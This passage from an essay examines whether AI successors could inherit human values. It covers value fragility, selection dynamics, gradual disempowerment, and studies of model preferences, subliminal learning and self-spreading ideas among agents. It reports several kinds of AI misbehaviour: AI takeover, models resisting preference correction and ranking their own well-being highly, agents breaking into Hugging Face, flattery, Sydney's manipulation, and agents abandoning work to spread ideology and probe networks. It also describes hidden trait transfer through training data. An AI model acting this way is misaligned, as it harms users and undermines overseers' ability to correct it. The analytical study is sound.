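| Twenty generations of embryo selection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably many |
| Merging by implant | Yes, for the human part | Usually | Yes at first, but less as the machine does more of the thinking | Yes | Yes, while the human still directs the machine |
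| Gradual uploading | No | Yes | Yes, if the upload is conscious, though it may still be someone else | Yes | Yes at first |
| AIs trained on human culture while humans dwindle by choice | No | Yes in numbers, but each AI differs greatly from any human | No | Yes | Depends on how people train them |
| A takeover by AIs with unrelated goals | No | No | No | Perhaps, if they learned from human writing | No |

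Counting how many relations hold would be a poor way to rank these futures. Twenty generations of embryo selection would preserve the line of biological descent, but they would take 500 to 600 years, so everyone alive today would die long before the end. Gradual uploading would break that line, but if Chalmers is right, it could carry living people and their friendships into the far future. Which future someone prefers might depend on whether she cares more about the people she knows or about the human line.

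Merging is the hardest to classify because it can change from one kind of transition into another without a visible break. All five relations hold while the human directs the machine, but most weaken if control passes to the machine, even though the same person is still alive.

The last two rows show that cultural inheritance guarantees little. The AIs that conquer us might have read the same books as the AIs that are our pupils. An AI that understands human kindness perfectly can use that understanding to manipulate kind people. The AI researcher at Faggella's New York symposium relied on cultural inheritance alone, but AIs that had killed us could have inherited our culture too.

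### Values without descent, and descent without values

Families treat biological descent as optional. An adopted child can inherit the family business, the recipes and the jokes, and nobody thinks the family has died out. If AIs were conscious, had learned from us and cared about what we care about, we could reasonably see them as carrying on our civilisation in much the same way. All three conditions matter. Aliens who happened to share our values would comfort a dying humanity, but they wouldn't be its heirs. Unfeeling machines could pursue our values perfectly in a world where nobody was left to benefit.

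But an AI that shared all our values would seldom want to replace us, because most people want their children to live and humanity to go on. A successor that loved music and mathematics but didn't care whether humans survived would have inherited only some of our values, and a successionist would have to explain why the others don't count. A replacement that shares human values makes the most sense if humanity is doomed anyway, or if people have freely stopped wanting it to continue.

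Descent without shared values doesn't guarantee a continuation either, as Patel's example of a future generation of Nazis showed. They would have the human ancestry that Panickssery cares about, but many of us would rather leave the world to kind AIs than to them.

Even so, descent might give us a special reason to want our descendants to live well, without giving us any reason to trust them with power. Parents often go on loving a child who rejects everything they believe in, and would feed him before a stranger who agreed with them. People who want the future to belong to our descendants often don't distinguish between caring about them and trusting them with power.

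Later beings also don't need to share every value we have now. A Roman senator who owned slaves would have been appalled to learn that his descendants would abolish slavery. We think they were right, and he could have understood at least one of their reasons, that slaves suffer. Our successors could likewise reject some of our values and still be a continuation of us, if we could come to accept their reasons.

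## How values pass from humans to their successors

A slave-owning Roman senator could have followed an argument against slavery because he and his descendants had some ways of thinking in common. People can therefore pass on more than a list of things they want. When one generation or kind of mind hands over to the next, the successors can inherit:

- Particular ends: what their predecessors wanted for its own sake, such as music or an end to hunger.
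- Ways of revising ends: the kinds of argument, experience and feeling that lead someone to want something different.
- Attachment to particular people: the wish that these individuals should live and do well, even if others would be more deserving.

Values, ways of reasoning and attachment to particular people may not all pass to a successor together. A daughter may give up her father's religion, argue against it in the way he taught her, and still sit by his bed in hospital. A charity's new director may pursue all of the founder's aims without caring what happens to the founder. Attachment matters a great deal to the argument about replacement, because an AI that valued human flourishing but had no attachment to anyone now alive might get rid of us to make room for people who flourish more easily.

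### How closely children resemble their parents

Children inherit values through genes and upbringing, but they resemble their parents fairly loosely. Across 131 studies and more than 45,000 pairs of parents and children, parents' and children's attitudes towards other social groups had a moderate correlation of about 0.3. So if a mother is one standard deviation more prejudiced than average, we should expect her child to be about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Parents' attitudes account for only about 9 per cent of the variation between children. Thirty studies of nearly 20,000 people found that parents also had a moderate effect on what their children wanted from work, and that children resembled their fathers less as they grew older. Parents and children usually agree much more closely about religion.

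Even this resemblance isn't all due to upbringing. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of the wish to leave a legacy, notes that shared upbringing usually has only a modest effect on siblings' adult traits compared with genes, though attitudes may be a partial exception.

Children also learn from everyone else around them. Psychologists often use Shalom Schwartz's list of ten kinds of values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those close to you), tradition, conformity and security. According to *Values as motivating factors for representatives of generation Z*, which uses survey data from 30 European countries and Israel, young people on average rank benevolence first and universalism second. If a girl and her parents all value kindness above power, she may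 not have learned this from them in particular, since nearly everyone has the same preference.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. They found clear differences between generations, but achievement and conformity stayed stable both within individuals and from one generation to the next. Millennials valued hedonism more than any older generation did. However, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which covers 11 years, found that older people valued hedonism more than younger ones. The results evidently depend a good deal on how researchers group people and adjust their answers, so estimates of how much human values change are only approximate.

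Much of the change in values comes from new generations replacing older ones rather than from people changing their minds. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* cites American data since the 1970s in which generations differed in how religious they were, but each generation changed little over time. Specific moral judgements, however, can change quickly. In Gallup's polls, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021.

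By the human standard, an heir can keep the broad ranking of values, differ on the details and reject some judgements entirely. Demanding a closer match from AIs would be unfair. But parents can tolerate a loose match because children start out weak and dependent, gain power over decades, and usually love the people they take it from.

### Copying a mind and training one

An accurate upload of a person would start with nearly all of her goals and attachments, along with her grudges and bad habits. Some of these might fade, since an upload that never gets hungry may stop caring about cooking. If its learning rules were faulty, its values could also drift slowly, because it would not have inherited her way of revising her goals. The larger loss would be the values of everyone who wasn't uploaded.

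AIs inherit values through several stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. To predict what a miser or a mourner will say next, the model has to represent what each of them cares about, but this training doesn't reward it for sharing those concerns. People or other AI systems then compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to judge its own answers by them.

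Some human values are lost at each stage of training an AI model. Human writing over-represents people who write a lot, and it records what they say more fully than what they do. Reward favours whatever looks good to the judge, and a model can flatter or fool the judge. Written principles depend on who drafts them, and the model has to apply them to cases the drafters never considered.

| Successors | Particular ends | Ways of revising ends | Attachment to particular people |
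|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Loosely, from parents and society | Largely, since they have human brains and human teachers | Usually strong, towards those who raised them |
| Uploads | Nearly all of one person's | Yes, if the copy learns as the brain did | Yes |
| Trained AIs | Those that the text, rewards and written principles reinforce | They can reproduce our arguments, but may not weigh them as we do | Little, unless developers train for it |

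An AI could also inherit our values and then argue itself out of them. Some philosophers claim that we have little reason to trust our moral beliefs, because evolution shaped them to help us survive and not to be true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that such arguments recommend drastic changes to human values, and that a system that became misaligned in response to them would probably be vulnerable to other failures too. Most people who encounter these arguments still love their children as before. An AI might share our values and our respect for argument but lack the stubbornness that keeps us from giving up those values in response to an argument.

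### Whether AIs are our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he starts from a general theory of selection in which DNA is only a special case. Some things tend to cause similar things to exist later, which have the same tendency. They spread wherever they can, and the later ones are descendants of the earlier ones. Hanson says that culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years, so anyone who picks up your habits is your descendant in this sense. AIs are picking up nearly everything in our culture that they can. He says evolved creatures indulge even very different descendants, while they are wary of even similar rivals who live alongside them, and he thinks advanced AIs are likely to be especially worth indulging.

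Hanson defines "descendant" very broadly. He accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they have little in common with you and soon stop. Nobody owes a pebble anything, so being a descendant can't by itself create an obligation. Hanson prefers descendants that inherit more of our features, need our support, seem likely to spread widely, and do little harm to other descendants. AIs that crowded out our children would do badly by that last standard.

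Several readers replied that people rarely value descendants just for being descendants. They love particular people, and they value humanity for what humans share, such as a human kind of experience. Instinct and tradition taught us to care about our children, and calling AIs our descendants doesn't make us care about them in the same way. These readers are right. Selection may explain why parents indulge their children, but parents evolved to respond to babies and relatives, not to anything that fits a definition of "descendant", so couples who use contraception are not mistaken about what they value.

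Hanson's contrast between descendants and rivals also depends on timing. AIs that don't exist yet may count as descendants today, but if they arrive within a few decades, most people now alive will live alongside them and may see them as rivals. Hanson says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals.

### How fragile values are

Hanson is fairly relaxed about how far AIs' values might differ from ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer about AI's dangers, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it reliably inherits the details of our morals and our "metamorals", roughly our ways of revising them. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if someone who values it creates it.

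To support this, he imagines minds that lack just one part of human values. A mind without our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted our feelings but didn't care whether they matched reality would feel that it had helped a friend when there was no friend. A mind that cared about everything except experience would make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

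Yudkowsky argues that evolution happened to give us a craving for novelty for its own sake, whereas most possible minds would explore only until they found a good option and then repeat it. If the craving were lost, no remaining mind would want to bring it back. Even a superintelligence would see no mistake to correct, because it would judge the loss by its own standards.

In "An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith repeats an observation by the researcher Katja Grace that each of these minds lacks some human value completely. That can be far worse than giving the value too little weight. As an invented example, suppose the value of a life is its pleasure p multiplied by its novelty n, and a mind has one unit of effort to divide between them, so that p + n = 1. An even split gives the most value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A mind that ignored novelty would put all its effort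 into pleasure and produce nothing of value. But a mind that favoured pleasure 60 to 40 would produce 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 96 per cent of the maximum.

Yudkowsky could reply that the example assumes the mind has the right idea of pleasure and novelty. Two ideas of novelty may agree in every training case and still differ in extreme cases. A very powerful mind would search a huge range of possible worlds for the one that best fits its idea, and that world might contain nothing we would call novel. Specialists call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

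Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply the argument to successionism in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. They say that they care about all minds, including ones made of transistors, and that humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they think most possible minds would not be cosmopolitan, meaning they would not value ways of life very different from their own. The first superintelligence would therefore probably take the resources that every other civilisation needed.

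Soares illustrates this with a parable in which some AI engineers reassure themselves that their system's goals will at least be complex. The system burns humanity and the aliens around other stars for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but they have no audience.

This argument is about possible minds in general, but companies train their AIs on human writing. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett predicts that even AIs with values unlike ours will probably be conscious and share our social and moral concepts. He is happy to grant them some control of the future, as he would to human children who don't share his exact values. The comparison is fair if AIs come to care about what those concepts describe, but an AI could understand pain without caring about preventing it, as a torturer does.

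### Whether a little kindness would be enough

An AI that shared few of our goals might still spare us if it cared slightly about the people already here. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, argued for this possibility in the discussion under Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He didn't dispute the title's claim, and he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. But he argued that humans care a little about what much weaker creatures want, and he saw no good reason to be nearly certain that AIs would not. Slight concern might be enough, since a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 20 times the energy humanity now uses.

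Soares doubted that humans have this kind of care. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend the money on helping the fish develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. Christiano answered that most people who try to help a creature and find that it hates their help will try something else.

Another participant hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a perfect future with no chickens in it. An AI could feel the same way about us. Someone else expected that after long reflection his kindness would favour the best minds that could exist over those alive in 2022, which is close to Shiller's reasoning. Only attachment to people who already exist, not general goodwill of this sort, protects them from an AI that can make better ones.

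It might not be good for us if an AI inherited only a trace of human values, either. One participant wrote that if an AI could pick up a trace of human kindness, it could also pick up a trace of our pleasure in watching enemies suffer, and that he might prefer an AI that simply killed everyone.

### Other people's values

Yudkowsky's argument is about machines, but Carlsmith points out that it applies to humans too. If a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, we have to ask how much people's values differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeats one blissful experience, or one where people spend their lives in experience machines, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, can agree about most things today with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering.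 But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city and then split.

People might converge on the same values if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Yudkowsky holds that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, so an AI that reflects on its goals could end up with almost any goals. The same should be true of a person. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that you could safely trust only yourself to rule the universe, and only for a moment, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change what you want.

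Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks that a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But his argument makes it hard to distinguish sharply between humans and AIs. If values are so fragile that any difference is ruinous, an AI that obeyed one person would be a catastrophe for almost everyone else. If the ordinary differences between people are tolerable, some differences between people and AIs may be too. It would then depend on how large those differences are, and they could still be very large, because humans have similar bodies, brains and childhoods, while an AI might have only our writing in common with us.

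Carlsmith thinks much of the apparent danger comes from imagining a single agent with unlimited power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one can do whatever they like to everyone else. So the problem is partly about the balance of power. He warns that a balance isn't enough, though, because those who care about good things need enough power to protect them. A world of rival AIs that each wanted a different kind of office supply might have no people left, even though no single AI ruled it.

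One of Carlsmith's readers objected to the idea that adding powerful beings with different values always makes us worse off. By that logic, population growth would harm us, yet he doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with eight billion. He thought that living beside many AIs might also be fine, unless they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. AIs may usually fall under that exception, because a company can run a million copies of one model at once, all with the same values from the start. Newborn humans, by contrast, belong to separate families and need other people for years.

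### What current models have inherited

Current AI models know a lot about human values, but knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) tests models' knowledge of values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) relies on that knowledge, using a majority vote of several models to decide which of Schwartz's ten values each question in an international survey is about.

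Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that might guide a model's choices. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders. Then they gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the numbers that best predicted the answers by the formula

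P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability. It gives 50 per cent if the two averages are equal and 84 per cent if the number is 1. If a model's choices were haphazard, no set of utilities would predict them well.

The utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also seldom had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce these cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. More capable models also had preferences more similar to each other's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect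 this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

If they are right, the models picked up some values from the text, and some of those values are recognisably human. GPT-4o's preferences, like most people's, gave more weight to a month's delay starting now than to one starting in a year. Larger models mostly gave low rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. They also gave low rankings to having their strongest preferences reversed. Most people would do the same, but in an AI this preference could be a problem if its makers need to correct it.

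Other preferences matched no familiar human morality. GPT-4o seemed to treat one Japanese life as worth about ten American ones, and its own well-being as worth more than a middle-class American's. These exchange rates are less solid than they sound. To calculate them, the researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the model's utility for N lives in each country. By that curve, one Japanese life equals N American lives when

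N = e^((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US)

The number a measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on quantity. Suppose the model prefers one Japanese life to one American life by 0.2 units. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.2 American lives to one Japanese life, but if a is 0.1, it is more than 7 to 1. So a shocking rate can come from slight favouritism combined with low sensitivity to quantity, a common human failing.

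The method has other weaknesses. The models could not answer that two lives were worth the same, and every choice was hypothetical. GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked directly, and it isn't obvious whether the denial or the pattern of choices better predicts what it would do. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in presentation can greatly alter the preferences models express in surveys. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, which suggests that it doesn't produce each answer independently. But a model that only represented what a helpful assistant would say might give the same result. The models they tested are now several generations old.

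*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares models with humans more directly. People and models wrote morals for stories, and then GPT-4o and Gemini each judged which of Schwartz's ten values every moral expressed. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9 per cent of the human morals and 2.6 per cent of the models' morals. Gemini's figures were 4.8 and 0.1 per cent. The judges disagreed so much about the human morals that the exact percentages are unreliable, but both found that human morals more often expressed none of the values. The models emphasised common values such as security and benevolence even more than people did, and emphasised power, achievement and hedonism less.

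Models seem to have inherited the values that people profess, but with less emphasis on ambition and fun. Readers in the same project strongly preferred the story morals written by models, so this change may be an improvement. But the moral a model writes for a story reveals little about how the model behaves in other situations.

Humans also don't share a single set of values for a model to inherit. For this reason, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four leading models with survey answers to 101 questions from each of 13 countries, including Egypt and Argentina. A model that matched the average of all 13 might still disagree with most people in each country.

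When Patel interviewed Carlsmith, Carlsmith noted that even people's words don't always reflect what determines their choices. Patel then suggested that professed values might become real ones. Parents punish children for saying things that go against their culture's values, and over time the children become like their parents, so models that learn to profess good values might come to hold them. But children also want the approval of people they love and admire, and nobody knows whether training gives a model anything similar. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though they had presumably learned from a great deal of writing that condemns breaking into other people's property.

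The AI researcher who told Vox's reporter that the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text was right to add "in some sense". Knowledge of what people loved would survive us, but a sealed library would preserve it more faithfully, and few people would be consoled if only a library survived. For his claim to mean more than that, the AIs would have to be moved by what they had read. So far, there is evidence that some AIs state fairly consistent preferences, many like ours and a few very strange. There is even less evidence that they would revise those preferences as we would. If the human spirit includes love for particular people, the AIs would also have to be attached to people, and it is a discouraging sign that one model ranks its own well-being above an ordinary American's.

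## How values change over many generations of successors

Suppose the first AIs to succeed us cared about people. They would build other AIs, which would build more in turn, and the humans who arranged the handover could not check all of them. If each generation passed on 99 per cent of the values it received, about 37 per cent would survive a hundred generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To keep 90 per cent for that long, each generation would have to pass on about 99.9 per cent.

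A hundred human generations take 2,500 to 3,000 years. A company that replaced its main AI model every three months would go through a hundred generations in 25 years, and AIs that designed their own replacements might take far less time.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that each generation copies only the one before. AI developers can keep their original principles and test each new model against them, just as a scribe who still has the original text can correct mistakes inherited from earlier copies. The calculation is too optimistic in another way, because it leaves out competition. Even if every AI copied its values perfectly, the most common values would change if some AIs made more copies of themselves than others.

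### Selection and copying errors

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that separates these two causes of change:

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly a member of the population holds some value, and z̄ is the average. A member's fitness w is the number of successors it leaves, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz is the difference in z between a member and its successors. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if members who hold the value strongly tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. E is the average over the population.

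The first term is selection, the change caused by some members leaving more successors than others. The second is imperfect transmission, the change caused by successors differing from the members they came from.

The Price equation does not refer to genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language, and it would work equally well for AIs. But Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation follows from definitions and makes no prediction by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. To forecast anything about AIs, we also need to know which of them will leave more successors.

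Suppose that half of a population of AIs hold some human value (z = 1) and have a fitness of 1.0. The other half don't hold it (z = 0), and have a fitness of 1.1 because they spend nothing on it. The average fitness is 1.05 and the average of z is 0.5. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages:

Cov(w, z) = 0.5 − (1.05 × 0.5) = −0.025

Dividing by 1.05 gives a change of about −0.024, so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.476 in one generation. If the holders also lose 0.01 of the value each time they make a successor, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.0 × (−0.01) / 1.05, which lowers the average by about another 0.005. The table continues the example, assuming that each group's fitness stays constant and that the holders lose 1 per cent of what remains in each generation.

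| Average of z | At the start | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying loss only | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.303 |
| Selection only | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.278 | 0.008 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.252 | 0.005 |

In this example, selection reduces the share of AIs that hold the value far more than copying errors do, even though no individual AI changes its values in the selection-only case. But the result depends on the 10 per cent handicap, which is an invented figure. With a 1 per cent handicap, 38 per cent of the population would still hold the value after 50 generations. If customers preferred AIs that held the value, giving them a 10 per cent advantage instead, more than 99 per cent would hold it.

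### Why caring might be a handicap

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect human interests to put a mind at a competitive disadvantage. Much of what makes human life worth living, such as music, humour and play, takes time and energy. These activities may have spread among our ancestors partly because they showed a person's health and intelligence. Bostrom imagined a future in which uploads or AIs could prove their abilities with less time and energy. Minds that gave up their hobbies, and perhaps handed over much of their thinking to standard modules, would then outcompete the rest, and they might not even be conscious.

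Carl Shulman replied to this kind of worry in a 2012 blog post about settling space. He argued that colonists who wanted to fill space with happiness could expand almost as fast as colonists who only wanted to expand, because they could put off most of the enjoyment until later. In Price's terms, an AI that loves music but plays none until the expansion is over has the same fitness as one that doesn't care about music, so the covariance between loving music and fitness is zero.

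This is a good answer for values that can wait, if the race ends and the winners can keep what they have. It works less well for values that limit how an agent may compete. An agent can't postpone honesty until after a negotiation, or postpone sparing a town until after it has used the land. Concern for the humans alive at the time is mostly a limit of this kind, so it may be among the harder values to keep under competition.

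Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will wear away these restraints. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: members of a population vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs seem to meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones and drop the ones that do badly.

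Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls the likely winners "selfish" because their behavior helps spread their own traits, whether or not they intend any harm. Similarly, a lion that kills another male's cubs spreads his own genes without intending to.

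The main objection is that people do much of the selecting. They bred wolves into dogs, which mostly like people. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, but decades of competition have mainly made browsers better. Customers also select, because they would leave a company whose AI robbed them. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model that did badly in internal safety tests was also a kind of selection.

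Hendrycks can answer that people select what looks useful to them, so an AI that hides its faults may sell as well as one that has none. Customers also like things that may not be good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its model GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. When the company replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users missed its warmth that OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days.

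He is less convincing about speed. He suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, with AIs rewriting their own code as often as thousands of times an hour. But selection requires a way to tell good versions from bad. Customers can't compare a thousand versions of a program in an hour, so they would never try most of those rewrites. Automated tests could work that fast, but they would select for whatever they measured, so it would matter a great deal who wrote them.

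Hendrycks gives good reasons to think that selection will act on AIs. Whether it acts against human values depends on who chooses the AIs, which at present is mostly people, and on how much they can see about the AIs they choose.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose that role without any AI seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't work without people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of America's national income has gone to labour, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.

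If AIs can do the work, companies that keep human workers will lose business to companies that don't. Wages will shrink, and ordinary people will have less power as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, because companies that no longer need staff can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

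In their discussion of culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competing to spread. Until now, ideas have needed living people to hold them, so a belief that destroyed its believers eventually died out. Such a belief could still kill a great many people first, but its need for living believers limited the harm. That limit would not apply to an idea that AIs could store, improve and pass on.

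Language models offer a small early example of how traits can pass to later systems. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney entered the text that companies use to train later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, can now fall into the role after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the character spread partly because language models can easily imitate it.

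People might stay comfortable through much of this. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In the worse outcome, AIs outbid humans for land and energy until many people can't meet their basic needs.

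*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this one assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a real weakness, because AI needs chip factories, electricity, investors and political permission, and people who are losing their livelihoods can strike, riot or elect a government that promises to stop it. This loss of power might therefore provoke the reaction that ends it, though perhaps in a very unpleasant way.

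Governments probably also listen to people for reasons other than needing them. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil, yet its politicians still have to win elections. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and many other oil states are not democracies. Norway also still needs its nurses and teachers, and nobody has yet observed a state that needed almost none of its citizens. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend somewhat less on its citizens, which is a reason to build them before AIs do most of the work.

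Another reply is that if AIs did what their owners wanted, they could help the owners notice the slide and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between the people and companies that use AIs. An honest AI adviser can tell a factory owner that everyone would be better off if all factories kept their workers, but the owner will still go bankrupt if she is the only one who keeps hers.

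### Enhanced humans and uploads

Transhumanists can't escape selection by keeping humans in control of the future. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares enhanced people to Spiegelman's monster, the product of a 1960s experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a virus's genetic material in test tubes with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of it to fresh tubes. The strands no longer had to infect anything, so shorter ones that copied faster took over. After 74 transfers, the strands were 83 per cent shorter than the originals.

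The essay argues that technology will likewise remove the constraints that make many human traits necessary. People who shed those traits could outcompete people who keep them. For example, if a drug removed the need for friendship, those who took it might work longer hours and end up running companies. Most people would probably refuse it, but their refusal would protect friendship only if the people who took the drug didn't gain much power over them.

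Among biological humans, this would be slow. With the 10 per cent handicap from the earlier example, 50 generations would take well over a thousand years. Big differences in family size can change a population faster. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today because they have many children and most of those children stay Amish. In Price's equation, high fertility corresponds to the selection term, and keeping the children in the faith corresponds to the transmission term. The Amish also show that selection doesn't always favour people who adopt the latest technology.

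The values of an uploaded population could change much faster, even if every copy were perfect. Imagine a thousand uploaded people, one of whom enjoys overwork and doesn't mind if her employer deletes her at the end of a job. If employers make a million copies of her and none of anyone else, she will account for 99.9 per cent of all uploads. Every copy would have human memories and psychological continuity with the original woman, but the population would have lost nearly all the variety of human values, along with most people's objection to dying.

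Employers copy the upload in the example because she doesn't refuse to live like that, so giving uploads the right to refuse wouldn't stop the copying. A law would have to limit how many copies anyone could make, and other countries would have to adopt it too.

### What models pass on to other models

Forecasts about selection are hard to test, but researchers can already study how traits pass from one model to another. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in "Subliminal Learning" that such text can carry traits that nobody can see in it. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. In one test, the student named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per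 cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had started as the same model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect much more fragile. LoRA is a low-compute training method that leaves a model's original settings unchanged and adds a small set of adjustable numbers. They varied the size of this addition and found that traits passed best when it was medium-sized. When they retrained the whole model, the effect disappeared.

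The effect also depended on the instructions the student was given. One student, a model called Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent when the researchers tested it with the same opening instructions as in training. Without them, the rate was 12.9 per cent.

These experiments used fairly small open models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it does the training that Cloud's team used. So subliminal learning may still matter in some commercial systems. But it looks like an unreliable way to pass values, good or bad, through many generations. It is more useful as a warning that removing passages that look harmful isn't enough to make training text safe.

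Models can also influence each other openly, by persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an AI agent to pass them on to other agents. They bred messages carrying these ideas by having a language model write variations and keeping the ones that spread best.

In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one of them an ideology, a drive to spread it and no tools except private messages. Benign ideas, such as a deep love of whales, spread in every model they tested. A message calling for AI supremacy spread in Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents that adopted the message dropped their work and wrote programs to spread it further, though they went as far as probing the network around them in only one trial out of 20.

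The other set-up was a chain of up to ten steps. At each step an infected agent met a new one, and the researchers then erased both agents' conversations, so an idea could survive only in the files the agents had written. When the message asked for a specific action, such as leaving an advert for a cryptocurrency, 88 per cent of infected agents saved it in the file that defined their identity. Those agents infected the next one 55 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had saved it elsewhere. On average, an infected agent infected the next one about half the time, which is enough for an idea to keep spreading to more agents if each infected agent meets more than two others.

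Some ideologies spread just as well at the end of the chain as at the start, but their content changed. One message began as an instruction for agents to write down their views on AI rights and invite the next mind to do the same. Later versions kept the invitation but no longer mentioned rights. Another began as praise for American technological dominance and ended as a note about the Linux software the agents were running on. This is a small demonstration of how a lineage can keep passing down a message after its original purpose has been lost.

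The danger was limited. When the researchers added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions, the agent resisted them almost completely, and some warned agents even persuaded others to drop ideas they had already picked up. The same method of breeding messages failed in a copy of a social network for AI agents, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no very successful self-spreading idea on the real network. All of this involved existing models over a few exchanges, so it is evidence about how ideas spread among AIs, not about how one generation trains the next.

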